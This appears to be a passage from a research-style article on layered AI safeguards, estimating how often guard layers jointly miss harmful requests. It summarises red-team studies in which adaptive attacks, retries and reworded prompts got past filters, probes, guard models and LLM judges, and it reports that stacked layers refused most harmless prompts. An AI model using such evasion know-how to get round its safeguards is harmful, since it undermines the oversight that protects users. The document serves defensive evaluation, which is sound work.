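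The formula assumes that the layers are independent, but the tester is trying to find out whether they are. Replacing the assumed odds ratio of 1 with the true value, 20.4, makes the estimate 20.4 times larger and gives the right answer, 20. But nobody can calculate the true odds ratio without knowing the missing number. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that this problem is general. Models with different assumptions about the unseen cases can fit the observed counts equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. The paper advises against producing an estimate if no assumption can be justified.

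A third layer allows a more flexible model but doesn't remove the problem. In the earlier example of 9,500 easy requests and 500 hard ones, two layers leave 329 requests unseen, and the simple formula estimates 3. With three layers, the standard model lets every pair be correlated and assumes only that there is no additional three-way interaction. It estimates about 1,870 unseen requests, but the true number is 266. The estimate is now too high instead of too low, and the observed counts would not reveal the error.

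Capture–recapture can work when one source of information differs in kind from the others. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested it on AI agents whose activity logs lost records during outages. Two logs that failed in the same outages gave an interval containing the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs (Theodoro excluded another 23 because of problems with their records). After Theodoro added a record of the changes the actions left in the system, a similar method produced intervals containing the true number in 269 of the same 277 runs. In separate simulations, the estimates went badly wrong when the logs lost slightly more of the actions that left no visible change, but the intervals barely widened.

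For guardrails, a comparable outside source would be a random sample of traffic that people read whether or not the layers flagged it. This takes a lot of reading because joint misses are rare. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and 2% of harmful requests get past both layers, readers will find about one joint miss in every 50,000 requests.

Planting known cases usually takes less work. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an evaluation of capture–recapture as a way to estimate how many defects software inspections had missed. Researchers put 15 to 29 known defects into each of four documents so they could compare the estimate with the true total. A tester who sends 1,000 known harmful cases through a stack also knows the true total and can count the joint misses directly.

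## A seven-layer defence measured under attack

Sending known harmful cases through a stack shows how often it fails on similar cases. An attacker searches for a case that every layer misses rather than drawing cases at random. They can keep trying after each failure and may need only one success.

### How much retrying helps

Three independent layers that each miss 5% of harmful requests jointly miss 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. If every attempt has a fresh, independent chance of that size, the probability that at least one of N attempts gets through is

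1 − (1 − 0.000125)ᴺ

This comes to about 71% after 10,000 attempts, and it passes 50% after about 5,500. A person would probably give up long before then, but a program could keep trying.

Real attempts, however, are not independent. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 safety document for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If retries were independent, the success rate would have passed 99% by the 24th attempt. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times.

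*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models retries by giving each attack its own unknown chance of success, s. The probability that all N attempts fail is the average of (1 − s)ᴺ over the attacks, which is at least (1 − average s)ᴺ. This again follows from Jensen's inequality, but here the variation in difficulty works against the attacker, who wastes many retries on attacks that have almost no chance of success.

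In the earlier example with easy and hard requests, three layers let through 53% of hard requests and about one easy request in a million. Suppose each retry rewords the request without changing its difficulty. Someone with a hard request will probably succeed by the second try, while someone with an easy one has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding within 100 tries. Averaged over all requests, 100 tries raise the success rate from 2.66% to only about 5%. If every try had an independent 2.66% chance of success, 100 tries would raise it to 93%.

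In this example, what an attacker tries therefore matters more than how many times they try. If disguising an easy request turns it into a hard one, its chance of success on a single attempt rises from one in a million to above 50%. The 2.66% figure assumes that only 5% of harmful requests are hard, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that share.

Retries also give a grader more opportunities to make a mistake. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated unchanged requests and found an apparent success rate of 100% when checking only for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and to 42% when the researchers read them informally. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks, so an attack success rate means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

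### Whether correlation matters against an intelligent attacker

Some critics think that studying correlation is pointless when the adversary is intelligent, because such an adversary can make safety techniques fail together even if they would almost never do so by accident. On this view, Dung and Mai were wrong to ask which techniques share failure modes.

The objection is partly right. In Littlewood and Miller's formula, the joint miss rate is the average of θ_A θ_B over all cases, weighted by how often each case occurs. An attacker can send only the case where θ_A θ_B is highest. Two layers with a φ of 0 on a test set may still both miss a disguise that isn't in the set.

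An older version of the objection holds that anyone who can defeat one defence can easily defeat a second copy. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that this depends on the attack. Suppose a company runs several servers and an intruder wants to corrupt all of them. If each server has its own strong password, the intruder's work grows in proportion to the number of servers. If all the servers have the same software flaw, the extra servers add very little work. If the intruder can use one corrupted server to subvert the rest, each extra server gives the intruder another way in.

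Even in the favourable case, the gain may be much smaller than the product rule suggests. Three four-digit codes take at most 30,000 tries to guess if each can be confirmed separately. They can take a trillion if all three must be right at once and the guesser never learns which one was wrong. Extra layers protect a system better if attackers learn little about them from a failed attempt.

Littlewood and Strigini also defend using probabilities for deliberate attacks, because the defender still doesn't know who will attack, when, or by what method. They accept that attacks differ from accidental failures in one important way, which is that once someone finds a hole, others may exploit it intensively until the owner repairs it. The time to the first success and the rate of success afterwards therefore need separate estimates.

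They advise measuring each defence separately for each type of attack. Suppose layer A misses 2% of type 1 attacks and 50% of type 2, while layer B misses 40% of type 1 and 4% of type 2. If the layers are independent within each type, the pair misses 0.8% of type 1 and 2% of type 2, so attackers who move entirely to type 2 can raise the joint miss rate only to 2%. If B had the same miss rates as A, the same move would raise the joint rate from 0.04% to 25%. Correlation between the layers' miss rates across attack types matters more when attackers can choose the type.

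The calculation is useful even if the layers aren't fully independent. Within each type, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the lower of the two layers' miss rates, so for the first pair it is at most 2% for type 1 and 4% for type 2. The remaining danger is a type of attack that nobody has listed.

Tests of complete systems show that layers can fail badly under attack, but that some safeguards make attacks much more expensive. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) reports that a staged attack by the research organisation FAR.AI raised the success rate against one layered test system from 0% to 71%. A year later, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get dangerous help from four leading models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok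 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The comparison covers whole products, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from layering.

### Seven layers and 100 harmful goals

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed examined the layers of a seven-layer stack individually, in pairs and together. They placed the layers around Vicuna-7B, an open chat model that resists attacks poorly, then repeated the work with Llama-2-7B, an open model that refuses much more readily. They used 100 harmful goals and 100 similar but harmless prompts from a public benchmark.

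For each layer and each goal, an attack program searched for a readable prompt that would pass the layer and still get a harmful answer. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every search three times, which gave 300 attempts per layer, and did the same with no layer in place. The results for Vicuna were:

| Layer | How it works | Attack success | Harmless prompts left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
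| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks unusual-looking text | 74% | 8% |
| Early probe | Reads activations near the start of the model | 75% | 15% |
| Middle probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 73% | 26% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation layer | Alters several copies of the prompt and follows the majority response | 65% | 20% |
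| Guard model | Llama Guard 3 8B checks the prompt and the answer | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference. The perturbation layer helped a little, and the other five left attack success within the undefended model's margin of error (69% to 79%).

Some of these layers performed much better against other inputs. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful goals when Alotaibi and Ahmed sent them as plain requests, but none of the prompts that the attack program had optimised. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from another attack that adds a string of improbable text, but none of the readable prompts. A tester who used only plain requests would have reported a miss rate of 11% for the probe, even though an adaptive attacker could get past it every time.

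### The correlation that appeared without any layers

For the 15 pairs that don't include the guard model, φ between the goals on which the attack succeeded ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had an average φ of 0.62, based on three estimates that ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair of layers exceeded that average by more than 0.03, which is well within the noise.

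The layers in the study still fail together far more than chance would predict. If attacks succeed on 74 of 100 goals against each of two layers, they would succeed against both on about 55 goals if the layers failed independently, and on about 67 with a φ of 0.62. But the experiment can't show that this is due to anything a particular pair has in common, because the undefended runs were correlated about as strongly.

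A φ close to 0.62 is expected for most of these pairs, because five of the six layers had no measurable effect on attack success. Attacking two such layers is almost the same as attacking the undefended model twice. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether two layers that both stop attacks would share weaknesses.

The guard model's pairs had much lower φ values, from 0.01 to 0.11, but these don't establish that the failures were nearly independent. With attack success rates of 3% against the guard and 72% against the likelihood filter, the highest possible φ is 0.11, which this pair reached. All nine attacks that got past the guard also got past the filter on the same goal. Nine cases are too few to prove a connection, since all nine would coincide about 5% of the time if the filter's results were independent of the guard's.

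The grader's errors do not seem to explain the main finding. One of the two researchers relabelled 618 of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts and called 494 of them harmful, while the automatic graders had called 402 harmful. With the researcher's labels, attack success rose by up to 6 percentage points per layer, and no pair of layers without the guard then had a higher φ than the one between undefended runs.

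### How much of it was difficulty

Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the correlation came from some goals being easier than others. They controlled for the attack's success rate on each goal with no layers in place. The average φ for pairs of layers that excluded the guard fell from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation. A separate calculation using their fitted model of difficulty put the share at 83%.

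On Llama-2, φ fell by only 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. The attack succeeded on just 15% of goals against that model, which left fewer successes for estimating a correlation. The three estimates of φ between undefended runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to serve as a standard for comparing pairs. The 71% figure is therefore specific to one weakly defended model and one attack. A second kind of attack on the same model gave 48%.

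Alotaibi and Ahmed first considered the explanation that every layer depends on the same protected model. If a prompt pushes that model into unusual behaviour, it may also confuse the filters and probes around it. They now say their measurements neither require this explanation nor rule it out. A proper test would keep the layers fixed and change the protected model. If the explanation is right, strengthening the model's own safety training should reduce the correlation that difficulty doesn't account for. That correlation was about as high on Llama-2 as on Vicuna, but this isn't a clean test because the probes were retrained and the attack succeeded much less often.

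### Layers that changed nothing

The correlations above come from separate attacks on each layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran one set of 800 attack prompts through every layer on Vicuna. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of them, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7, the middle probe blocked 30, and the guard model blocked 786.

The two layers that blocked nothing therefore had a φ of exactly 1 with each other and with the undefended model. Four of the stack's layers did almost nothing against this attack, so any diversity statistic for those four would mainly describe the model behind them.

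On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its φ with the undefended model was 0.965 because almost all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked 295, and its φ was lower, at 0.52, because many of those prompts would have succeeded without the filter.

Comparing separate attacks can also make a layer look worse than it is. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on 50% of goals behind the perturbation layer and 15% without it, but the search against the layer had found stronger prompts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the same prompts to the undefended model, 42% succeeded, compared with 53% behind the layer. The remaining difference could be chance, though the layer might also do some harm. The layer follows the majority of several responses, and the majority will be wrong if small alterations to the prompt make the model comply more often.

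### Multiplying attack success rates

Without the guard model, the other six layers let through 57% of attacks when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked them as one assembled stack. Someone who had only the separate results might have multiplied the six attack success rates:

0.75 × 0.75 × 0.74 × 0.73 × 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.14

The estimate of 14% is about a quarter of the true rate, more because it counts the model's own effect six times than because the layers are correlated. Even with no layers, 26% of attacks on Vicuna failed because the model refused or gave a useless answer. The stack contains the model only once, but multiplying the six rates counts those failures six times. If all six layers did nothing, 74% of attacks would succeed against each one, and multiplying those rates would give an estimate of only 16%.

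To count the model once, divide each layer's rate by 0.74, which gives the share of otherwise successful attacks that still succeed with the layer in place. Then multiply the six results together and multiply by 0.74 for the model. The same answer comes from dividing the original product by 0.74 five times:

0.14 / 0.74⁵ = 0.64

The corrected estimate is slightly above the measured rate:

| Way of estimating or measuring | Attacks that get through six layers |
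|---|---|
| Product of the six attack success rates | 14% |
| Goals on which all six separate attacks succeeded | 47% |
| Attack on the assembled stack | 57% |
| Product that counts the model once | 64% |
| Best single layer alone | 65% |

The 64% is only a rough prediction. The rates come from separate random searches, and two layers score above 0.74, which would mean that they helped the attacker. Treating those two as having no effect gives 62%. Both figures assume that the layers' own effects are independent, but these effects were so small that correlation could make little difference. If each layer stopped most attacks, correlation would still be a problem after correcting for the model's refusals.

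The second estimate in the table, 47%, is the share of goals on which the attack succeeded against every layer separately (the intersection). It doesn't assume independence, but it was still 10 percentage points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of layers as assembled stacks. The intersection was 7 to 9 points too low for every pair, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its better layer did alone.

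They attribute these gaps to interactions between layers, which tests of single layers can't detect. Chance in the search could instead explain much of the difference. Two runs against the undefended model each succeed on about 74% of goals, but because their outcomes are imperfectly correlated (φ = 0.62), both succeed on only 67%. Two layers that did nothing would therefore have an intersection of 67%, while a stack of them would let through 74%, a gap of 7 points that is about what the study found. One of the pairs combined the likelihood and token-anomaly filters, which together blocked almost nothing and so had little opportunity to interact.

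Whatever the cause, an operator who relied on the intersection would have expected too much from the stack. The six layers together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best layer alone. The improvement was about 7 points, not the 17 that the intersection implied. On Llama-2, the six-layer stack let through 6.3% of attacks, which was more than the intersection of 1.3% and more than the 5.3% that its best layer let through alone.

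The complete stack, including the guard model, let through 2.3% of attacks on Vicuna, while the guard model alone let through 3.0%. The study is too small to show whether the other six layers caused that difference.

### What the stack did to harmless prompts

The extra layers meant fewer answers for ordinary users. The complete stack left 83 of the 100 harmless prompts unanswered, compared with 26 for the guard model alone. Even the six-layer stack that let through 57% of attacks left 82 unanswered.

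Testing the layers one at a time would not have predicted this. When Alotaibi and Ahmed did so, 60 of the harmless prompts were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused all of those and another 23 that no layer had refused alone. Two of the layers rewrite or add to the prompt. Together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone, and the probes then read activations from a model that is processing the altered text.

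The study also calculates that independent layers would have refused 81% of the harmless prompts, close to the measured 83%. But that calculation counts the model's own refusals seven times, as the product of attack success rates does. The undefended model refused 8 of the harmless prompts. Counting those refusals only once lowers the prediction to 68%, so interactions between the layers probably caused more refusals than the comparison with 81% suggests.

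The stack answered 2 of a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that tend to provoke unnecessary refusals. Llama-2 refused half of the first set even without any layers, and with the full stack it answered none of the prompts in either set.

### A second attack reached different goals

Only the guard model's 3% looks strong in the table of layers. To test how much that result depended on the attack, Alotaibi and Ahmed used a second program, in which another language model rewrites the prompts. This program tried about 24 candidates per goal, while the first tried about 720.

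Six of the seven layers let through fewer of these attacks, as expected from such a small search, but the guard let through 19%, more than six times its earlier rate. Across the three runs, the second attack got past the guard in 55 cases where the first failed, and the first got past it in 6 cases where the second failed.

The first program mostly surrounded a request with other text, which the guard recognised as an attempt to get around the rules. The second could reword the request until it looked harmless. An operator who had tested only the first attack would have picked the right layer to keep but badly underestimated how often it fails. Any φ calculated for this stack would likewise apply only to one set of layers, one protected model and one kind of attack.

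### What changed between the two versions

Alotaibi and Ahmed posted the first version of their study in August 2026 and the revised one in November. The versions tested the same kinds of layers on the same two models but differ on several important results for Vicuna:

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Attack runs per layer | 1 | 3 |
| φ for the 15 pairs without the guard | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
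| Value used for comparison | 0 | 0.62, from undefended runs |
| Intersection for six layers | 19% | 47% |
| Attacks that got through six layers | 0% | 57% |
| Attacks that got through the guard | 1% | 3%, or 19% with the second attack |
| Harmless prompts the full stack refused | 81% | 83% |

The first version found a positive correlation for all 15 pairs and concluded that multiplying success rates systematically overstates a stack's protection. Every pair let through more than the product predicted, by up to 17 percentage points. But an excess of that size could arise without the layers sharing any weakness, because the undefended model gave harmful answers to only about 63% of the attacks. Two layers that did nothing would both let through that same 63%, while the product would predict about 40%, a gap of 23 points.

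It also discussed the two probes, the pair with the highest φ, at 0.75. Their correlation remained strong after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, which suggested that the probes shared a mechanism. That result changed when the researchers used the majority of five grader verdicts or set the thresholds on different data, and they withdrew the interpretation before the revision. The revision found that the pair's φ, now 0.65, was not clearly higher than the φ for repeated undefended attacks.

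In the first version, no attack got through the assembled stack of six layers, so the intersection of 19% appeared too pessimistic. In the revision, 57% of attacks got through, so the intersection of 47% was too optimistic.

Several things changed at once. The new search started from prompts that already worked against the undefended model, and the researchers set the thresholds on outside data instead of the harmless test prompts. In the first version, the threshold change alone had raised attack success behind the token-anomaly filter from 35% to 64%. It is unclear from the two versions which change mattered most for the stack, but the 0% result clearly came more from a weak search or strict thresholds than from any lasting strength in the layers.

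Both versions found that the guard model alone was about as effective as the whole stack, and that the stack refused most harmless prompts. Neither finding depends on the comparison between pairs.

### The age of the models

Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B are 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters, much smaller and weaker than current frontier models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds against a model's misuse safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons, it lists 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. The undefended Vicuna gave harmful answers to 7% of plain requests and 74% of optimised ones, but the tests are too different to compare directly.

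Fewer attacks would succeed against newer models, which would make dependence between the layers harder to measure with this method, but the layers would not necessarily be more independent. This difficulty had already appeared with Llama-2, where none of the 300 attempts against the complete stack succeeded. The study also covers only single-message attacks, so its results may not apply to long conversations or to instructions hidden in documents. They may also not apply to the private safeguards of large AI companies.

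## Which pairs of layers fail together and which do not

The seven-layer study provides little evidence about pairs in which both layers work. Two other studies compare more capable layers. Yang measured how often a rule layer and several LLM judges miss the same agent actions, and Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with classifiers that read the text of a conversation. Both found less overlap between layers that work in different ways than between layers of the same kind, but neither showed that any two layers are independent.

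### A rule layer and four judges

Yang used 1,119 agent actions from three collections. The rule layer's developers had tuned it on 300 of them. They wrote another 630 later and patched the rules when one exposed a gap. The remaining 189 come from an area the rules did not target, which includes cloud services, databases and software packages. According to the labels, the gates should block 560 actions, allow 379 and only warn about 180. Yang left the 180 out of the error counts. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers.

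The judges were three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Yang counts a "review" verdict as a catch in the lenient count of misses and as a miss in the strict count.

The correlated pair and the nearly independent pair described earlier both include Opus. Under the lenient count, it shared 29 misses with Haiku, about five times as many as expected, but only 7 with the rule layer, about as many as expected. The other pairs followed the same pattern. The table uses the strict count and gives the number of independent layers that would let through as much as each stack did:

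| Stack | Harmful actions that got through, out of 560 | Equivalent independent layers | Value under full dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic judges | 35 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.32 | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 and an Anthropic judge | 27 to 32 | 1.34 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

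The rule layer paired with any one judge let through fewer harmful actions than all four judges combined without it. Under the lenient count, however, the four judges together let through 5, and three of the four rule–judge pairs let through more. The median correlation (φ) was 0.43 between two judges and 0.01 between the rule layer and a judge.

The advantage of rule–judge pairs over judge pairs was more stable than the miss rates. When Yang collected the Anthropic judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions, the Sonnet judge's misses fell from 95 to 21 under the lenient count, mostly because the version had changed. But under the strict count, rule–judge pairs were still worth 1.88 to 2.18 layers, and judge pairs 1.20 to 1.37. Rule–judge pairs came out ahead in all three collections, but each collection is too small to establish the difference on its own, and most of the confidence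 intervals overlapped.

Yang also checked whether disguised commands explain why judges fail together. They did not seem to, since two judges were less likely to both miss an action if it hid or encoded a command. The counts are small, though, as no pair of judges both missed more than three of those 65 actions.

### Judges from different vendors

The GPT-5.5 pairs did slightly better than pairs of Anthropic judges, but this may not be due to the change of vendor. Yang took the GPT-5.5 verdicts from an older collection, in which GPT-5.5 judged actions in batches of 90 and the model version and settings were not recorded.

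Yang added a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, sent it one action at a time and recorded the version that answered. On 431 harmful actions, DeepSeek paired with each of the other four judges counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers under the strict count, no more than a pair of Anthropic judges. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 counted as 1.26 layers and had a φ of 0.50, while DeepSeek and the rule layer counted as 1.83. On these actions, replacing the second judge with the rule layer therefore added about half a layer, while using a judge from a different vendor added almost nothing.

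The rule layer and DeepSeek each wrongly flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and 6 of those were the same. No other judge shared more than one false alarm with the rule layer. Together the pair flagged 28 harmless actions, instead of the 34 they would have flagged with no overlap. This is the ideal combination described earlier, in which layers miss different harmful cases but wrongly flag the same harmless ones. With only six shared cases, the pattern could be a quirk of this data.

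### How much dependence is still possible

All four rule–judge pairs failed Yang's test for independence, which requires an odds ratio between 0.5 and 2, but this does not mean they are strongly dependent. For the rule layer and Haiku, the 90% interval ran from 0.56 to 2.32. At the upper end, they would share about 14 misses, compared with 8 if they were independent. Haiku and Opus actually shared 29. The upper limits for the rule layer's pairings with Opus and Sonnet were lower than for its pairing with Haiku.

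The interval for GPT-5.5 was wide, from 0.31 to 10.02, because this judge missed only 8 actions under the lenient count. The data are therefore consistent with the rule layer missing more than half of the actions that GPT-5.5 misses. Under the strict count, the pair with Sonnet met the criterion before Yang corrected for testing four pairs, but not after.

Yang fixed the criterion after analysing an older set of verdicts, so the test was not fully blind. But Yang kept the limits even though one odds ratio from that set, 2.19, fell outside them. The best reading is that nobody has detected a correlation between these rules and judges, and that a strong one is unlikely for three of the four pairs.

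### Why independence is not enough

The rule layer's 52.9% miss rate was measured on the 87 harmful actions among the 189 unfamiliar ones. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if the two are fully independent. A second judge does about as well, since Opus missed 29 of the 59 actions that Haiku missed.

The rule layer's advantage largely disappeared on the unfamiliar actions. Yang made 12 comparisons between rule–judge pairs and pairs of judges. Under the strict count, the rule–judge pair was significantly better in all 12 on the 630-action collection, but in only one on the unfamiliar actions. The rules also flagged 22.4% of the harmless unfamiliar actions, compared with 2.1% of the harmless actions in the 630-action collection.

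Yang (2026) explains in *AgentTrust* why the rules did so badly. A rule can match some dangerous commands by their text, such as an instruction to delete everything on a disk. Other dangerous commands differ from routine ones only in their purpose. For example, an agent can use the same program to send usage statistics or stolen passwords, sometimes to the same approved address.

Yang wrote a pack of rules for cloud services to test whether more rules would help, and compared each verdict with the correct one. The share of correct verdicts rose from 40% to 70% on cloud accounts and secrets, but stayed at 29% for databases, 50% for software packages and 59% for monitoring tools. A Claude Opus judge scored 86%, 80% and 78% on those last three.

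A judge can't resolve every such case either. In one of Yang's examples, an engineer runs a command to read a stored secret while fixing a fault, and an intruder runs exactly the same command to steal the secret. Any layer that reads only the command must give both the same verdict. To tell them apart, it would need other evidence, such as the user's request.

The pack also shows that improving one layer does not always improve the stack. It cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% under the strict count, but on the unfamiliar collection, all four judges already caught every harmful action that the pack newly caught. The joint misses of the rules and GPT-5.5 on that collection therefore did not change. They made up a larger share of the rule layer's remaining misses, which raised the φ between the two from 0.10 to 0.15 without making protection any worse.

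A direct count of added catches is more useful. Four judges can form four different stacks of three. Under the strict count these stacks let through 98 harmful actions, counting an action again for each stack that missed it. Yang then added one more layer to each stack:

| Added layer | Its own miss rate | Extra catches, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with the pack | 11.1% | 86 |
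| The remaining judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rule layer and the average judge have nearly the same miss rate, but the rule layer catches four times as many of the actions that the other judges miss. Even the simple list, which misses six out of seven harmful actions, catches a few of those.

### When "send to a human" counts as a catch

GPT-5.5 was the judge, mentioned earlier, that returned "review" on 47 harmful actions. The other judges did so on 2 to 17, and the rule layer on 3. Five of Yang's conclusions depended on how to count these verdicts:

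| Measurement | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.33 or more |
| Comparisons in which a rule–judge pair significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Extra catches when GPT-5.5 joined the three Anthropic judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers for GPT-5.5 and an Anthropic judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

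Yang describes all five as reversals, though several are only changes in size. For instance, GPT-5.5 goes from by far the most accurate judge to about level with Opus, which missed 10.9% under the strict count. In every row, counting reviews as catches made GPT-5.5 look more useful.

The right count for an operator depends on what happens after the request for review. Yang had no data on human reviewers, but if a reviewer wrongly approves a fifth of the harmful actions they receive, GPT-5.5's miss rate is (8 + 0.2 × 47) / 560, or 3.1%. If no reviewer is available, the rate is 9.8% if the software runs the actions anyway and 1.4% if it stops them, but stopping them also blocks harmless actions sent for review.

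### Actions from another team

Yang's own project produced all three collections, so Yang also tested the rule layer and three Anthropic judges on 558 risky code snippets from RedCode-Exec, a public set from another team. Under the strict count, the rule layer missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%.

The rule–judge pairs were also much less independent than they had been on Yang's own actions. On a scale where 0 is full dependence and 1 is independence, they scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Much of the correlation arose because some snippets were harder than others for every layer. After Yang adjusted for difficulty, two of the three rule–judge pairs had no detectable correlation, but the pairs of judges were still correlated.

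The labels may have contributed to the joint misses, because the test treats every snippet as something the gates should block and Yang counted a warning as a miss. If several layers judged a snippet only mildly risky, it became a joint miss. But independence would have helped little here, because two independent layers with miss rates of 77% and 60% would still both miss about 46% of snippets.

The result weakens any general claim that rules and judges fail separately. The two failed separately on actions that at least one of them usually caught, and most of those actions came from collections that the rule layer's developers had used to improve it.

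### A probe and an external classifier

Anthropic's earlier system had separate filters for the user's request and the model's answer. Some attacks disguised both the request and the answer, so that neither looked harmful alone. In Anthropic's study, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often per attempt as in the earlier system. One layer that receives all the evidence can therefore work better than two that each receive part of it.

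The researchers trained a probe on the protected model's activations and compared it with two external classifiers, which are separate language models that read the text. One was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was about a third its size. All three learned from the same kind of data. On about 7,000 exchanges from testers trying to obtain information about weapons, the Haiku classifier's scores had a lower rank correlation with the probe's scores than with the smaller classifier's.

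Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two external classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which makes the results look better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well. The probe learned from labels produced by another Anthropic classifier, so all these layers could still have learned the same mistakes about what counts as harmful.

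Rank correlation measures how similarly two classifiers order exchanges from least to most suspicious, not how often both miss the same exchange. Suppose two classifiers score 1,000 harmful exchanges, and each misses the 10 it scores lowest. If both miss the same 10 but order the other 990 at random, their rank correlation is only about 0.03, but φ is 1. If instead each classifier's 10 lowest exchanges are the other's next 10, and their orders otherwise match, their rank correlation is above 0.999, but they share no misses. The probe's lower rank correlation is a good reason to test it alongside a classifier, but only a count of shared misses at the chosen thresholds would show how well the pair works.

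Anthropic's final system is a cascade rather than a veto stack. The probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight, so a low score from the probe can outweigh a high score from the classifier.

Testers tried to obtain detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of them:

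| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The compute savings are very large, but the evidence for better protection is weaker, because at the rate found for the cascade of two external classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about half the time. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions partway through.

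After about 1,700 hours of work, no tester had found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final system. The cascade of two external classifiers had passed the same test, but experts outside the testing programme later found such methods against it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Choosing the next layer

For an operator adding a second layer, these results suggest starting with candidates that read different evidence from the first, such as the model's activations, the answer as well as the request, or the user's permissions, because no method can recover information that a layer never receives. A different method can still be enough, since Yang's rules and judges read the same text and missed different actions.

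The operator should then check that each candidate works on the inputs it will face. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes and language models at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. Their chosen probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an LLM judge, had the following miss rates:

| Type of request | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
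|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Hidden in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New disguises written by a model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A simpler probe missed 13.7% of short requests and 99.1% of requests in long prompts, a difference that a test with only short requests would not have shown. When Kramár and colleagues sent only a probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of error were wide. They did not report how often both missed the same request.

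A layer can also seem independent because it detects something irrelevant. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the early probe scored 0.87 at distinguishing two collections of harmless prompts but only 0.64 at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It mostly detected the topic, so its errors could easily differ from those of a real harm detector without making it useful in combination with one.

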